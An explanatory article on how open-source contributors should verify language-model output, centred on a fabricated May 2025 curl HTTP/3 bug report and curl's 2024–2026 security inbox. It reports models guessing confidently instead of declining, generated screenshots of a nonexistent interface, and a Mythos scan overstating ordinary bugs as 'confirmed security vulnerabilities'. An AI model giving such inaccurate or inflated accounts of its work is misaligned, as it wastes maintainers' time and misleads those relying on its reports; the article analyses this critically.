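# Verification duties of software contributors who use language models for debugging, research and API lookup

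## What has to be checked, and who does the checking

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and pass on. Most large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser, accept work from outsiders. Many of these contributors now ask a language model (an AI system that produces text or code from a prompt) why a program fails, how a function behaves or what a standard requires. The answers are often right, but when a contributor passes on a wrong one, somebody in the project has to find the error. Verification duties are the checks that a project expects people to make before they share such answers. Some projects write these duties down as rules, while others rely on custom.

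### How a claim reaches a maintainer

A contributor is anyone who sends code, bug reports, comments or documentation to a software project, usually through a public site such as GitHub. Contributors report a fault by opening an issue, which is public, and submit a fix by opening a pull request, a proposed code change that automated tests then check. They normally send a suspected vulnerability, a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, to a private address so that the project can repair it before attackers hear of it. In each case a maintainer, who decides what the project accepts, reads the submission, asks questions or requests changes, and then merges or closes it.

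A contributor can use a model before any of this becomes visible, for example to diagnose a bug by pasting an error message into a chat and asking for the cause. Neil (2026) describes the result from a maintainer's side in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*: issues now often arrive with a generated analysis, and vulnerability reports with a generated fix.

Contributors also use language models for research, such as finding out what a standard requires or why a project dropped a feature. The Decoder reported that search was a leading use of AI in Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, at 54.1%.

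The remaining use is API lookup. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs, together with the rules for calling them. Here is one call, in the language Python:

`"a,b,c".split(",", 1)`

In Python, `"a,b,c".split(",", 1)` splits the text at most once and returns two pieces, "a" and "b,c". A developer who has forgotten what the 1 means can open the documentation or ask a model. In a Stack Overflow survey (2026), 58% used AI alongside technical documentation and only 1% used AI alone. Using both does not mean that they checked the model's answers against the documentation.

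### Why a fluent answer is not evidence

A model generates text that is likely given its prompt and training data, and a false sentence about a function can be as likely as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and false. Any model can do the sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They then prove that

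err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is the rate at which it missorts an even mix of valid and false statements, |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which they argue is small after this stage. When a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones, the ratio nearly vanishes, and the model errs at least about twice as often as it missorts. Spelling has patterns, so sorting is easy. Birthdays have none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

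Many details of software seem to be arbitrary facts, like birthdays, that can't be worked out from a pattern the way spelling often can. For example, the word "split" doesn't tell a reader whether the 1 in `"a,b,c".split(",", 1)` counts cuts or pieces. In Python it counts cuts, and the line returns `["a", "b,c"]`. In JavaScript it counts pieces, and the same line returns only `["a"]`.

After the second stage refines the model, developers measure it with tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so training for such tests favours guessing. Human ratings add to this effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings makes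 the model favour confident, fluent answers too.

Current models differ a good deal in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, which implies wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. It therefore gave a wrong answer instead of declining on roughly two thirds of the questions it failed to get right. For Gemini 4 Argon the same share was 4%. But a reader still cannot tell from a single paragraph of output whether it is correct or confidently wrong.

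Even a model that never guessed would have trouble with dates and versions. Its training text stops at some point, so later changes are missing unless the model can search or somebody supplies them. The text also mixes material on old and new releases. For example, the Python call `"test_login".removeprefix("test_")` requires version 3.9 or later, so advice to use it can be correct for newer versions but fail in a project that runs on 3.8.

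An agent, which is a model that can also run commands, read files and edit code, removes much of this difficulty because it can open the installed version and try the call. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the clearest before-and-after account. When Mozilla's engineers had GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 read Firefox's code for vulnerabilities, there were too many false alarms for the method to be practical at scale. Later they gave newer models the means to write and run test cases, which let the system discard suspected bugs it could not reproduce. Firefox shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, of which 271 repaired bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal library, describes a similar change in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026). Most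 of the fixes people send him are now in roughly the right place, whereas earlier ones were simply wrong.

A test run still shows only what happened under its own conditions. One of the Firefox test cases altered the browser's colour picker to imitate a user's choice. Others assumed that an attacker already controlled one of the browser's sandboxed processes. Mozilla's engineers knew about these conditions and allowed them. An outsider who forwarded such a result without mentioning the alteration or assumption would be claiming more than the test supports.

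Someone also has to check that the run took place, because a model's statement that a test passed is just more model output. The evidence needed is a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the bug on demand and that somebody else can run. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) quotes a mentor who received generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist.

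### Four questions inside one claim

Suppose a JavaScript project splits lines such as "name,role,team" with `line.split(",", 1)`, and a model's diagnosis is that the call silently discards data and that this is a vulnerability. The diagnosis contains several claims, and a contributor can confirm one and overlook the rest.

Contributors can check in seconds whether something a model named exists by searching the source code. The search is still worth making, since *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names that five recent models mentioned did not exist.

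To check that the function behaves as described, the contributor runs the call in the version the project uses. Here the description is correct, because the call returns the name and drops the rest. If the project had been in Python, the diagnosis would have been false even though the function exists.

Whether that matters depends on the program. If it only ever needs the name, dropping the rest is intentional and there is no bug. A technically accurate contribution can therefore still be useless. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports from Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, that much generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom. Different contributors there had patched the planning of nested queries, each for some new query, and each patch caused wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting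 the patches and began work on a general design.

A contributor also has to check a bug's severity rating, because the same fault can be minor or serious. A lost field might leave a blank in a table, or it might remove a restriction on what a user may do. Each project defines its own scale. Mozilla rates a vulnerability high if ordinary browsing can trigger it, moderate if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps, and low if it is merely annoying, like a safe crash. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating does not mean that an attacker could take over a computer with that bug. Mozilla assigns the rating from symptoms such as a program using memory it has already released, generally without building an attack, and a real attacker would usually need to chain several bugs together. A contributor who copies the word "high" into a report and adds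 "remote takeover" is therefore claiming more than the rating supports.

An agent helps most with checking existence and behaviour, because running code can settle both. Relevance and rating depend on what a project promises its users and what it assumes about attackers. An agent can read some of this in the documentation, but only the maintainers know a good part of it.

### Who pays for the check

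A model can report a "problem" in some code within seconds, but refuting the report can take a maintainer hours. Mozilla calls answering such reports "slow and expensive". This is partly because a single input that triggers a bug proves that the bug exists, while showing that it does not exist requires following every path by which it might occur. A vague report leaves many paths to check.

*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examines the policies of 209 projects. Several, including NumPy, SciPy and Jellyfin, accept code written with a model if the contributor discloses it, but forbid model-written issue descriptions. One reason to treat the two differently is that tests can catch bad code, whereas a report of an imaginary bug looks like a real one until somebody tries to reproduce it.

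Writing a plausible patch used to take days of learning the project. That effort filtered out some submissions, and a patch was a sign that its author cared and might stay. In September 2026, one account opened 12 pull requests at DataFusion in under three hours. By mid-October the project had 500 open pull requests, up from about 300 in the summer.

Afroz and colleagues found that across 294 widely used projects, the merge rate for one-time contributors in 2025 fell about 18% below what earlier trends predicted. A decline in quality could explain this, but so could maintainers becoming stricter or too tired to look. Because the change reached all of open source at once, there was no unaffected group of projects to compare with. Some projects have reacted drastically. For example, the curl data-transfer project ended its bug bounty in January 2026.

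Contributors should check a model's claims themselves, even though maintainers know the code and would often be quicker at checking a single claim. A maintainer who wants a model's opinion can ask a model, as DataFusion's guidelines point out. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, adds that going through a human "meat proxy" only creates work. If anybody can generate the claim, checking it is most of what a contributor can still offer.

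The compiler project LLVM calls work that shifts this burden onto maintainers an "extractive contribution". The idea comes from the writer Nadia Eghbal, who applied it to any contribution that takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth to the project's producers. LLVM's golden rule is therefore that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time its reviewers spend on it.

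The first draft of the policy, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, applied the term "extractive" more broadly, to anything made with a tool or needing significant revision. Members objected that this would label every tool-assisted change extractive. One example in the discussion was support for a niche processor, which takes a lot of work to review and is useful to few people, but shouldn't be rejected for that reason alone. The current policy applies the term to sending maintainers a model's *unreviewed* output.

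That wording differs slightly from Eghbal's, since an unread patch may be excellent and a careful human one may not be worth the time it takes to review. For factual claims, the narrower wording is more useful, because contributors know whether they have checked something but can only guess what it is worth to the project. Evidence also reduces the reviewer's work. LLVM's example of a good submission includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning, so the reviewer does not have to work that out by hand.

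### Checking and declaring

Many projects also ask contributors to disclose that they used a model and what they used it for. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular repositories and found 118 with a policy on AI, 51% of which required disclosure. Disclosure is mainly meant to help reviewers, who can look harder at the places where models tend to fail. But disclosing that a model produced a diagnosis does not test whether the diagnosis is correct. Robles and German therefore treat disclosure as useful for transparency but too weak to show that a contributor stands behind the work.

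Reviewers cannot count on contributors to disclose AI use. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, reports that contributors disclosed it in 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. These are the worst cases, and maintainers picked them out partly by intuition, so the disclosure rate for contributors in general may well be higher.

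Licensing is a separate duty. A contributor must have the right to submit the code, and tests cannot establish that. Licensing questions rarely arise when the model supplies only a diagnosis or a fact about a function, and settling them does not show whether the diagnosis is right.

More of the policies, 74%, required a "human in the loop", typically someone who has read the output, understands it and can explain it. This is closer to verification but still falls short, because a contributor can understand and explain a model's account of a bug without having reproduced the bug.

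## A fabricated bug report taken apart: curl, May 2025

In May 2025 the curl project received a report of a vulnerability that did not exist. The report included instructions for reproducing the bug, debugger output and a severity rating. The curl team later made it public, so outsiders can work out which checks would have exposed the fabrication and roughly how long each would have taken.

curl is a command-line tool for transferring data over the internet, together with libcurl, a library that lets other programs do the same. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, used the report as an example in a conference keynote. The slides, Stenberg (2026), in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, put the project at 180,000 lines of code and one full-time employee. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, covered the talk and gives Stenberg's estimate that up to 30 billion copies of curl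 are in use, in phones, cars and games consoles among other things. Until January 2026 the project paid $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Reporters sent them in through HackerOne, a website that handles such rewards for many organisations.

The report was about HTTP/3, a version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The IETF standard *HTTP/3* (RFC 9114, 2022) defines how HTTP runs over the transport protocol QUIC. One connection carries many streams, and each stream usually carries one request and its response. A browser needs a page's style sheet before its photographs, so it can tell the server which streams matter most. In HTTP/2, browsers originally did this by declaring that one stream depended on another, forming a tree of dependencies. If stream 3 depends on stream 7 and stream 7 depends on stream 3, the dependencies form a loop, and a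 program that doesn't check for loops may follow it forever.

### What the reporter sent

On 4 May, the anonymous HackerOne user evilginx (2025) claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* to have crashed curl 8.13.0 by making two streams depend on each other. According to the report, a malicious server could use this loop to make curl corrupt its own memory. The attacker could then stop the program or perhaps run code on the victim's computer.

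The first piece of evidence was a patch for aioquic, a Python library for QUIC, that would add a function for sending the looping priorities. A short server program filled some streams with long runs of the letter A and then called that function. A script started the server and pointed curl at it.

The report then presented a session in GDB, a debugger that shows where a program stopped and what the processor held at that moment. The session placed the crash in a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` and gave an exact memory address. One of the processor's registers held the value 41 repeated eight times. Because 41 is the hexadecimal code for the letter A, a security engineer would take this as a sign that the server's data had ended up where it should never be.

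evilginx also supplied a rule for detecting the attack on a network, some advice on hardening HTTP/3 software, and a rating of High, on the grounds that the attacker could act remotely and before any login.

The parts of the submission fit together well enough that Stenberg thought it looked legitimate, according to Brockmeier. It has small flaws. A comment in the server program gives the number of streams as 100, but the code opens 50. The overview mentions remote code execution, but the risk summary does not. The crash is listed under "Expected Output", so it is unclear whether anyone had seen it. But people who have found real bugs also write sloppy reports, so these flaws don't show whether the bug was real.

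### Five checks, cheapest first

The times here are rough estimates for a developer who has the usual tools installed but has never worked on curl.

The quickest check is to look at the two short codes near the top of the patch, which takes a minute at most and needs no tools. When git, the program most projects use to track changes, produces a patch, it computes these codes, or hashes, from the contents of the file before and after the change, and they look random. The two in evilginx's patch are 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, in which digits and letters alternate in almost perfect order. A real hash starts with 1a2b3c4 about once in 268 million times, so git almost certainly did not make the patch. The bug could still be real, since somebody could type a patch by hand to illustrate a real attack.

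Testing the patch takes two or three minutes, including the time to download aioquic. `git apply --check` checks whether a patch fits without changing any files. The patch's header lists nine added lines, but only five follow, so git would reject it as corrupt. Correcting the count would not help, because git also has to find the existing lines around the insertion. The security researcher Harry Sintonen, who went through the report, concluded that it patched code that does not exist (Sintonen, in *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*).

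This failure casts doubt on the rest of the report, because the server program calls the function that the patch was supposed to add. Without the patch, the server cannot send the loop, so there is no crash for GDB to record. evilginx could conceivably have pasted a garbled copy of a working patch, but an honest reporter could clear that up by sending the right file.

Searching for the function named in the crash takes about five minutes if the developer looks in the right places. curl normally relies on ngtcp2 for QUIC and nghttp3 for HTTP/3, so a function missing from curl's own code could still exist in one of those libraries. A careful contributor downloads the source of all three at the versions in use and runs `git grep` in each. The function does not exist, as Stenberg told the audience. The name also links ngtcp2, which handles only QUIC, to an HTTP/3 task, though a newcomer could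 hardly be expected to notice that.

Finding the name in the code would not have proved the claim either. Gooding (2025), in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports*, quotes Seth Larson, who handles security reports for several Python projects, including the HTTP library urllib3. Someone had complained that urllib3 was insecure because it used SSLv2, an obsolete encryption protocol. The name SSLv2 was in the code because urllib3 explicitly disables the protocol.

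Looking up stream dependencies in the standards takes perhaps fifteen minutes. Stenberg explains on the "Prioritization" page of his book *HTTP/3 Explained* that the base HTTP/3 standard does not define priorities. *Extensible Prioritization Scheme for HTTP* (RFC 9218), by Oku and Pardue, is a separate standard that covers priorities for both HTTP/2 and HTTP/3. It defines only two settings for a stream, urgency and "incremental". Urgency is a number from 0 (most urgent) to 7, with a default of 3. "Incremental" is true or false and indicates to the server whether the browser can use the response piece by piece.

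Neither setting can refer to another stream, so no combination of them can create a loop. evilginx's patch gives each stream a "weight" and something it "depends on", which are terms from the old HTTP/2 scheme. Oku and Pardue explain that the old scheme suited HTTP/3 poorly because it ranks streams relative to one another, and HTTP/3 does not guarantee that messages on different streams arrive in order. In their own scheme, clients send priority updates to servers, but in evilginx's attack the server sends them to the client.

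RFC 9218 rules out evilginx's explanation. It requires receivers to ignore priority settings they do not recognise, and a client that follows it has no dependency tree in which a server could create a cycle. The standard cannot prove that a client is safe, however, because a hostile server can send anything it likes and the client may crash on it.

Running the whole reproducer is the slowest check. It could take an hour, because many installed copies of curl lack HTTP/3 and the developer may have to build one that has it. Stenberg reports that the crash does not happen. A crash would have settled the argument in evilginx's favour, regardless of the hashes. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, but here the broken patch and the missing function already explain why curl did not crash.

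The first three checks take less than ten minutes in total. If evilginx had run any test, the checks would have been even quicker, because evilginx would have known which versions to look at.

Stenberg also has a faster method, which is to look at the style. The slides list excessive politeness, flawless English, capitals throughout the title, many bullet points and great length. These are decent clues to who or what wrote a report, but weak evidence of whether the bug exists. According to Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025), curl accepts that non-native English speakers may use a model to help them write, and a true report polished in this way would look just as suspicious. The method also misses some bad reports. Stenberg complains in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) about equally worthless submissions that nobody can immediately attribute to a model.

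### The exchange that followed

curl's developers did not stop after ten minutes. Stenberg said at the keynote that he had been "a little bit inexperienced back then" and had "wasted far too much time" on the report, without putting a figure on it.

Checking such a report takes time because a developer who cannot find a function has to consider whether somebody renamed it or the reporter used another version, and will naturally ask the reporter. According to Sintonen, evilginx answered such challenges by pointing to older or newer versions of the components and citing commit hashes, the codes that identify recorded changes in a project's history. Those hashes did not exist either. Each answer took evilginx almost no effort and gave the developers another version to search.

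Stenberg says this is typical. In his account, such reporters answer a question with a long apology and then change the subject, because they are only copying text between the maintainer and a model. A curl developer who posts as icing told evilginx that this report "and your other one seem like an attack on our resources". A Hacker News commenter quoted the remark in a thread that frontpage reproduces. The other report was probably one about HTTP/2, because its HackerOne number is only twelve lower.

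In the end evilginx closed the report as "Not Applicable". Gooding points out that this status does not lower a user's reputation on HackerOne, which otherwise limits how many reports that user can file. The curl team responded by publishing the report. By 6 May Stenberg had announced that reporters would have to declare any use of AI and that curl would immediately ban anyone who submitted fabricated material. In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg compared the situation to a denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to knock a system offline) and said curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help.

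Sintonen and Gooding both treat evilginx's report as deliberate fraud, and they note that other organisations appear to have paid the same account for similar submissions. Sintonen's explanation is that an organisation without its own experts may find it cheaper to pay the reward than to hire someone to refute the claim. In his slides, Stenberg is more charitable about reporters in general and says that many of them really believe they have found something.

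Payments elsewhere don't show that evilginx knew this report was false, so I would not treat the fraud as proven.

A rule that asks contributors to check their claims works only if they care whether those claims are true. When a contributor is lying, the project has to test the evidence itself or refuse reports that include none.

Under the username bagder, Stenberg keeps a public list of such reports, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*. By 23 November 2025 it contained 36 reports. Evilginx's is number 15, and the 21 after it are newer. Nine are titled as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. The title of number 35 advertises a working demonstration and output from a memory checker. Stenberg used his own judgement about which reports a model wrote, and he left out several other submissions that looked suspicious.

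In the thread on frontpage, one commenter suggested that curl should reject any report that names neither a line of source code nor a specific input that triggers the problem. That would save time on vague reports, but evilginx's report would have passed because it came with a server to supply the input. To catch reports like that, somebody also has to run what the reporter sends.

### A real bug in the same part of curl

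The story evilginx told was plausible. Imperva (2016) had announced four major flaws in HTTP/2 software, including a "dependency cycle attack". As Imperva described it, a malicious client sends requests whose dependencies form a loop, and the server gets stuck trying to process them. SecurityWeek reported that version 1.7.0 of nghttp2, an HTTP/2 library, fixed the flaw, which could have let an attacker stop a server or even run code on it.

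evilginx's report has the same loop and the same two consequences. It replaces HTTP/2 with HTTP/3 and has the server attack the client. A model that had absorbed accounts of the older attack could easily produce this variation, though nobody has shown that it happened that way.

A year later curl turned out to have a real memory error involving stream dependencies. *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) is curl's official advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-10536. "UAF" stands for use after free, which means that a program uses memory it has already freed. The error occurs when an application tells libcurl that one HTTP/2 request depends on another, resets the handle (the object that holds the settings for a transfer), and then disposes of the handle. The reset frees the memory that holds the dependency information, and the disposal then tries to change that memory.

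The error was present in every version from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0. So curl 8.13.0, in which evilginx reported memory corruption from stream dependencies, did contain a memory error in its handling of them. But nobody could have found it by following the report. evilginx's script ran the curl command-line tool, which the real flaw does not affect, and connected over HTTP/3, while the faulty code handles HTTP/2. An application triggers the real flaw by making three calls in a particular order, and no unusual message from a server is needed.

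Developers judging by plausibility could therefore reasonably have believed evilginx's fabricated report, because they remembered the 2016 attack, and dismissed the real bug, because they knew that HTTP/2 has abandoned stream dependencies and that hardly any application sets them.

The real report passes the checks that the false one failed. The functions exist, and libcurl's documentation describes them. A short program can call them in the stated order, and valgrind, a tool that tracks how a program uses memory, then reports the error. A debug build of libcurl stops by itself. A developer who knows C could probably do all this in twenty minutes.

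evilginx rated the imaginary bug High, while the curl team rated the real one Low because an application has to use one of two "extremely rarely used" options before anything can go wrong. The team fixed the real bug by dropping the feature, so setting a stream dependency does nothing from version 8.21.0 onward.

On the day it announced the dependency flaw, the project published curl's *CVE-2026-11352* (2026), which describes a bug that lets a malicious HTTP/3 server stall curl. That is close to what evilginx had claimed, but versions before 8.18.0 do not have the bug, so someone who tested 8.13.0 in May 2025 would correctly have found nothing.

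A model also contributed to the true report. The curl team credits CVE-2026-10536 to Joshua Rogers of the security company AISLE, and AISLE (2026) presents it as a find by its AI system. The company has a product to sell, but curl's developers confirmed the bug themselves. AISLE also reported a second use-after-free involving the dependency tree, which occurs when an application duplicates a handle. That bug was also real but did not receive a CVE number.

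## One project's security inbox: curl from 2024 to 2026

evilginx's report was one of several hundred that the curl security team read between 2024 and 2026. Stenberg published counts throughout, so outsiders can follow how the mistakes in such reports changed as models improved.

The most useful number is the confirmed rate, the share of vulnerability reports that maintainers accept as real vulnerabilities. An unconfirmed report may still describe an ordinary bug worth fixing. The rate depends on how the team distinguishes vulnerabilities from other bugs, and people disagree about that. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites outsiders to argue when they think the team has got this distinction wrong.

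### From one in six to one in twenty

curl began paying rewards in 2019. By January 2024 it had paid out more than $70,000 and received 415 reports, according to Stenberg, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The team had confirmed 64 of them, or 15%, as security problems. Another 77 typically described ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% were neither, but Stenberg did not find them much of a burden, because bad reports were usually easy to spot and quick to close.

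Reports written with models could take longer. Stenberg described two early ones. In one, from autumn 2023, someone claimed the day before curl was due to disclose a serious flaw that the code changes for it had already leaked online. The reporter said they had used Bard, then Google's chatbot, which had mixed up details from older flaws. The team closed that report quickly.

On the morning of 28 December 2023, a user with a decent record on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, and proposed a fix. Nineteen minutes later, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, got a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon. The good English and the proposed fix made the report take longer to reject, because he had to go further into the code before he could be sure it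 was wrong.

By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine. Stenberg classed about 20% as AI slop, meaning worthless reports made with a model. This obvious slop can't explain the low rate, because removing it would have raised the genuine share only to about 6%. Nobody could firmly attribute most of the failed reports to a model, although Stenberg suspected that many of them involved one.

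curl received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025, and Stenberg later put the figure at three or four. In one of his weekly emails, *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, Stenberg counted twelve HackerOne submissions in seven days and not one confirmed vulnerability. Nine more followed over Christmas, according to his email of 27 December 2025. One was real, and the longest ran to 736 lines. In January seven arrived within sixteen hours. Some of those described real bugs, Stenberg's email of 16 January 2026 reports, but none was a vulnerability.

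In his keynote on 1 February 2026, Stenberg estimated that one report in six had once identified a real security flaw, but that by then only one in 20 or 30 did. curl had just stopped paying rewards for security reports.

AI tools were also finding real flaws in curl during these months. Two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE, ran their AI tools on the code and gave the team 809 potential issues. The team confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's email of 17 October 2025. According to his email of 13 December 2025, all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI tools, while two of that week's six HackerOne reports were plain slop.

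### Declarations, bans and ridicule

Before ending the rewards, curl tried to change how reporters behaved. From May 2025, its submission form required them to declare any AI use. Those who did could expect follow-up questions to test whether there was an intelligent person behind the report, as Stenberg put it in the post that Willison reproduced. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting AI use. They had little reason to be honest, since they could avoid the extra questions by denying it.

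The team also banned offenders, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. For the same reason, losing HackerOne reputation for a bad report meant little to newcomers. Others suggested a fee that curl would refund for good reports. Stenberg thought it would probably reduce the number of bad reports but would be hostile in a project meant to be easy to approach, and curl had no way to handle the money.

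Public ridicule worked somewhat better, but it didn't stop the reports. In January 2026 a reporter whom Stenberg had mocked on the social network Mastodon complained that he had "ruined their professional life". Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the person only by a hacker alias, but he conceded that such a person might be a teenager who had made one mistake. He still defended ridicule as a way to teach people never to report a bug they don't understand and can't reproduce.

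That rule is sensible, but none of these measures enforced it. The declaration covered only whether someone had used AI, and someone who honestly said yes might have checked everything. Bans and ridicule came after the team had spent time on the report.

The curl project ended its rewards to remove the reason for sending guesses. Stenberg had doubted in 2025 that this would be enough, because many reporters seemed to sincerely believe they were helping.

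### The reversal in spring 2026

When the rewards ended, curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived, but Stenberg wrote in an email of 12 February 2026 that slop had already reached the new inbox. The team soon regretted the move, partly because GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports and gave the team no way to publish invalid ones. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

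In his email of 13 March 2026, Stenberg said only that the amount of slop "may" have dropped. Six weeks later, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) declared the slop problem over. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, as it had before the surge in slop. More of the remaining reports described real bugs than before. Nearly all the reporters were using AI, judging by the wording and the frequency of detailed duplicates.

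The improvement lasted. In October 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports had been practically gone since spring. In an email on 12 June, he had projected that curl would publish more than 70 vulnerabilities that year, compared with the 81 that the reward programme produced between 2019 and July 2025.

### Why the cause is uncertain

A reader asked Stenberg what curl had done to bring this about. "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", answered bagder (2026).

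Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had also seen security reports improve, and people from more than twenty said yes, including Django, git and the Linux kernel. This is the best evidence that the improvement at curl had a wider cause, since curl's decisions about rewards and platforms are very unlikely to have affected reports sent to other projects.

But between 1 February and 1 March, curl had ended the rewards, moved to GitHub and moved back. The disappearance of fabricated reports and the arrival of many good ones may also have different causes. Perhaps the people who guessed for money left, while others with better models found more real bugs. Or perhaps the same people kept sending whatever their model produced, and its output was no longer fabricated. Stenberg's totals would be the same in both cases.

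The other projects are a useful but imperfect comparison. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and people with a flood of reports were more likely to answer. Rewards were also changing outside curl. Stenberg mentioned in an email of 11 April 2026 that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, had paused its payouts.

The platform is the least likely explanation, because slop arrived on both sites and quality rose after curl had returned to the old one. Better models are the most likely explanation for the good reports, since AI tools were already finding real vulnerabilities in December, before the rewards ended. It is less clear why the fabrications stopped. Separating the effect of better models from that of ending the rewards would require before-and-after counts from a project that kept paying the same rewards through the same site.

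Cost may matter too. Reports stopped for several days in late April 2026, and in an email on 24 April, Stenberg wondered whether the jokes blaming the pause on higher prices for AI use had some merit.

### Five "confirmed" findings

In spring 2026 Anthropic offered some open-source projects access to Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted the offer but never received access. Instead, someone who already had the model scanned curl for him, and he received the results on 6 May.

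The scan covered 178,000 lines. Several copies of the model read different files in parallel, and the main session then checked each suspected flaw against the source code before recording it. The resulting list contained five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the curl security team spent some hours on the five findings. The team accepted one as a vulnerability, with a severity of Low, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were shortcomings that curl's API documentation already described.

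Catching those three errors required checking the code's behavior against curl's documentation. Rereading the source could not have caught them, because the code did what Mythos said it did. Suppose a function's documentation warns that callers must limit the length of their input. A model can show that overlong input causes trouble, and a second reading of the code will confirm it, but the function has no vulnerability because the caller has ignored the warning.

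The same scan produced about twenty other bugs that Mythos did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model's bug reports were therefore reliable, but its classification of bugs as security problems was much less so, although five findings are too few to give a meaningful percentage.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing, but one scan of curl could not establish that. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone, as he acknowledged. Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 bugs in Firefox.

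A month later, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026, the engineer found 22 issues of varying severity, one of which the curl project treated as a vulnerability. Most of the others were bugs or unclear documentation.

### A serious flaw found with OSS Scanner

In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time with OSS Scanner, a new tool from the company that presumably relies on its AI models. A malicious server could interrupt an upload over HTTP/2 in a way that made curl keep using memory it had already freed. If the server's data landed in that memory, the attacker might be able to run code on the victim's computer. Tong supplied a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.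 Stenberg explains that an attack would need an upload of about the right size, a particular pattern of memory use and several other conditions, and would most likely just crash curl. The team therefore rated the flaw High rather than Critical. It also brought the next release forward by two weeks.

Anybody who had learned from Mythos's five findings to ignore severity claims would have been wrong about this one.

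### Why real faults get the wrong rating

In 2024 and 2025, the typical bad report from a model described an overflow or a function that did not exist. By late 2026, the typical bad report described a real but harmless bug as a vulnerability. Searching the code exposes an invented function in minutes, but judging whether a real bug is a vulnerability requires knowing how people use the software and what its developers have promised.

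Programs can combine libcurl's many options in almost endless ways. Stenberg says many of the newer claims come about when a model keeps trying combinations until something unexpected happens. The result is real, but there may be no existing program that uses that combination, or the fault may appear every time, so any developer who wrote such a program would notice it at once.

One dispute about certificate checking shows how the curl team reasons about such cases. A website's certificate can cover a family of names, so one for `*.example.com` covers `www.example.com`. curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot, although the specification does not allow this. This was a real bug in a security check, and the team fixed it in December 2025.

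But the team declined to call it a vulnerability. The internet's naming system does not allow names that begin with a dot, so a victim's computer could only find such an address if somebody had entered it on that computer by hand. The attacker would also have to run an impostor server at that address. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. MITRE sided with curl in June 2026, after asking the team for its reasons three times.

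A generous rating can waste the time of people outside the project. Because so many devices contain curl, security teams around the world check whether they need to update whenever a curl flaw gets a CVE number, even if the flaw could never have hurt anybody.

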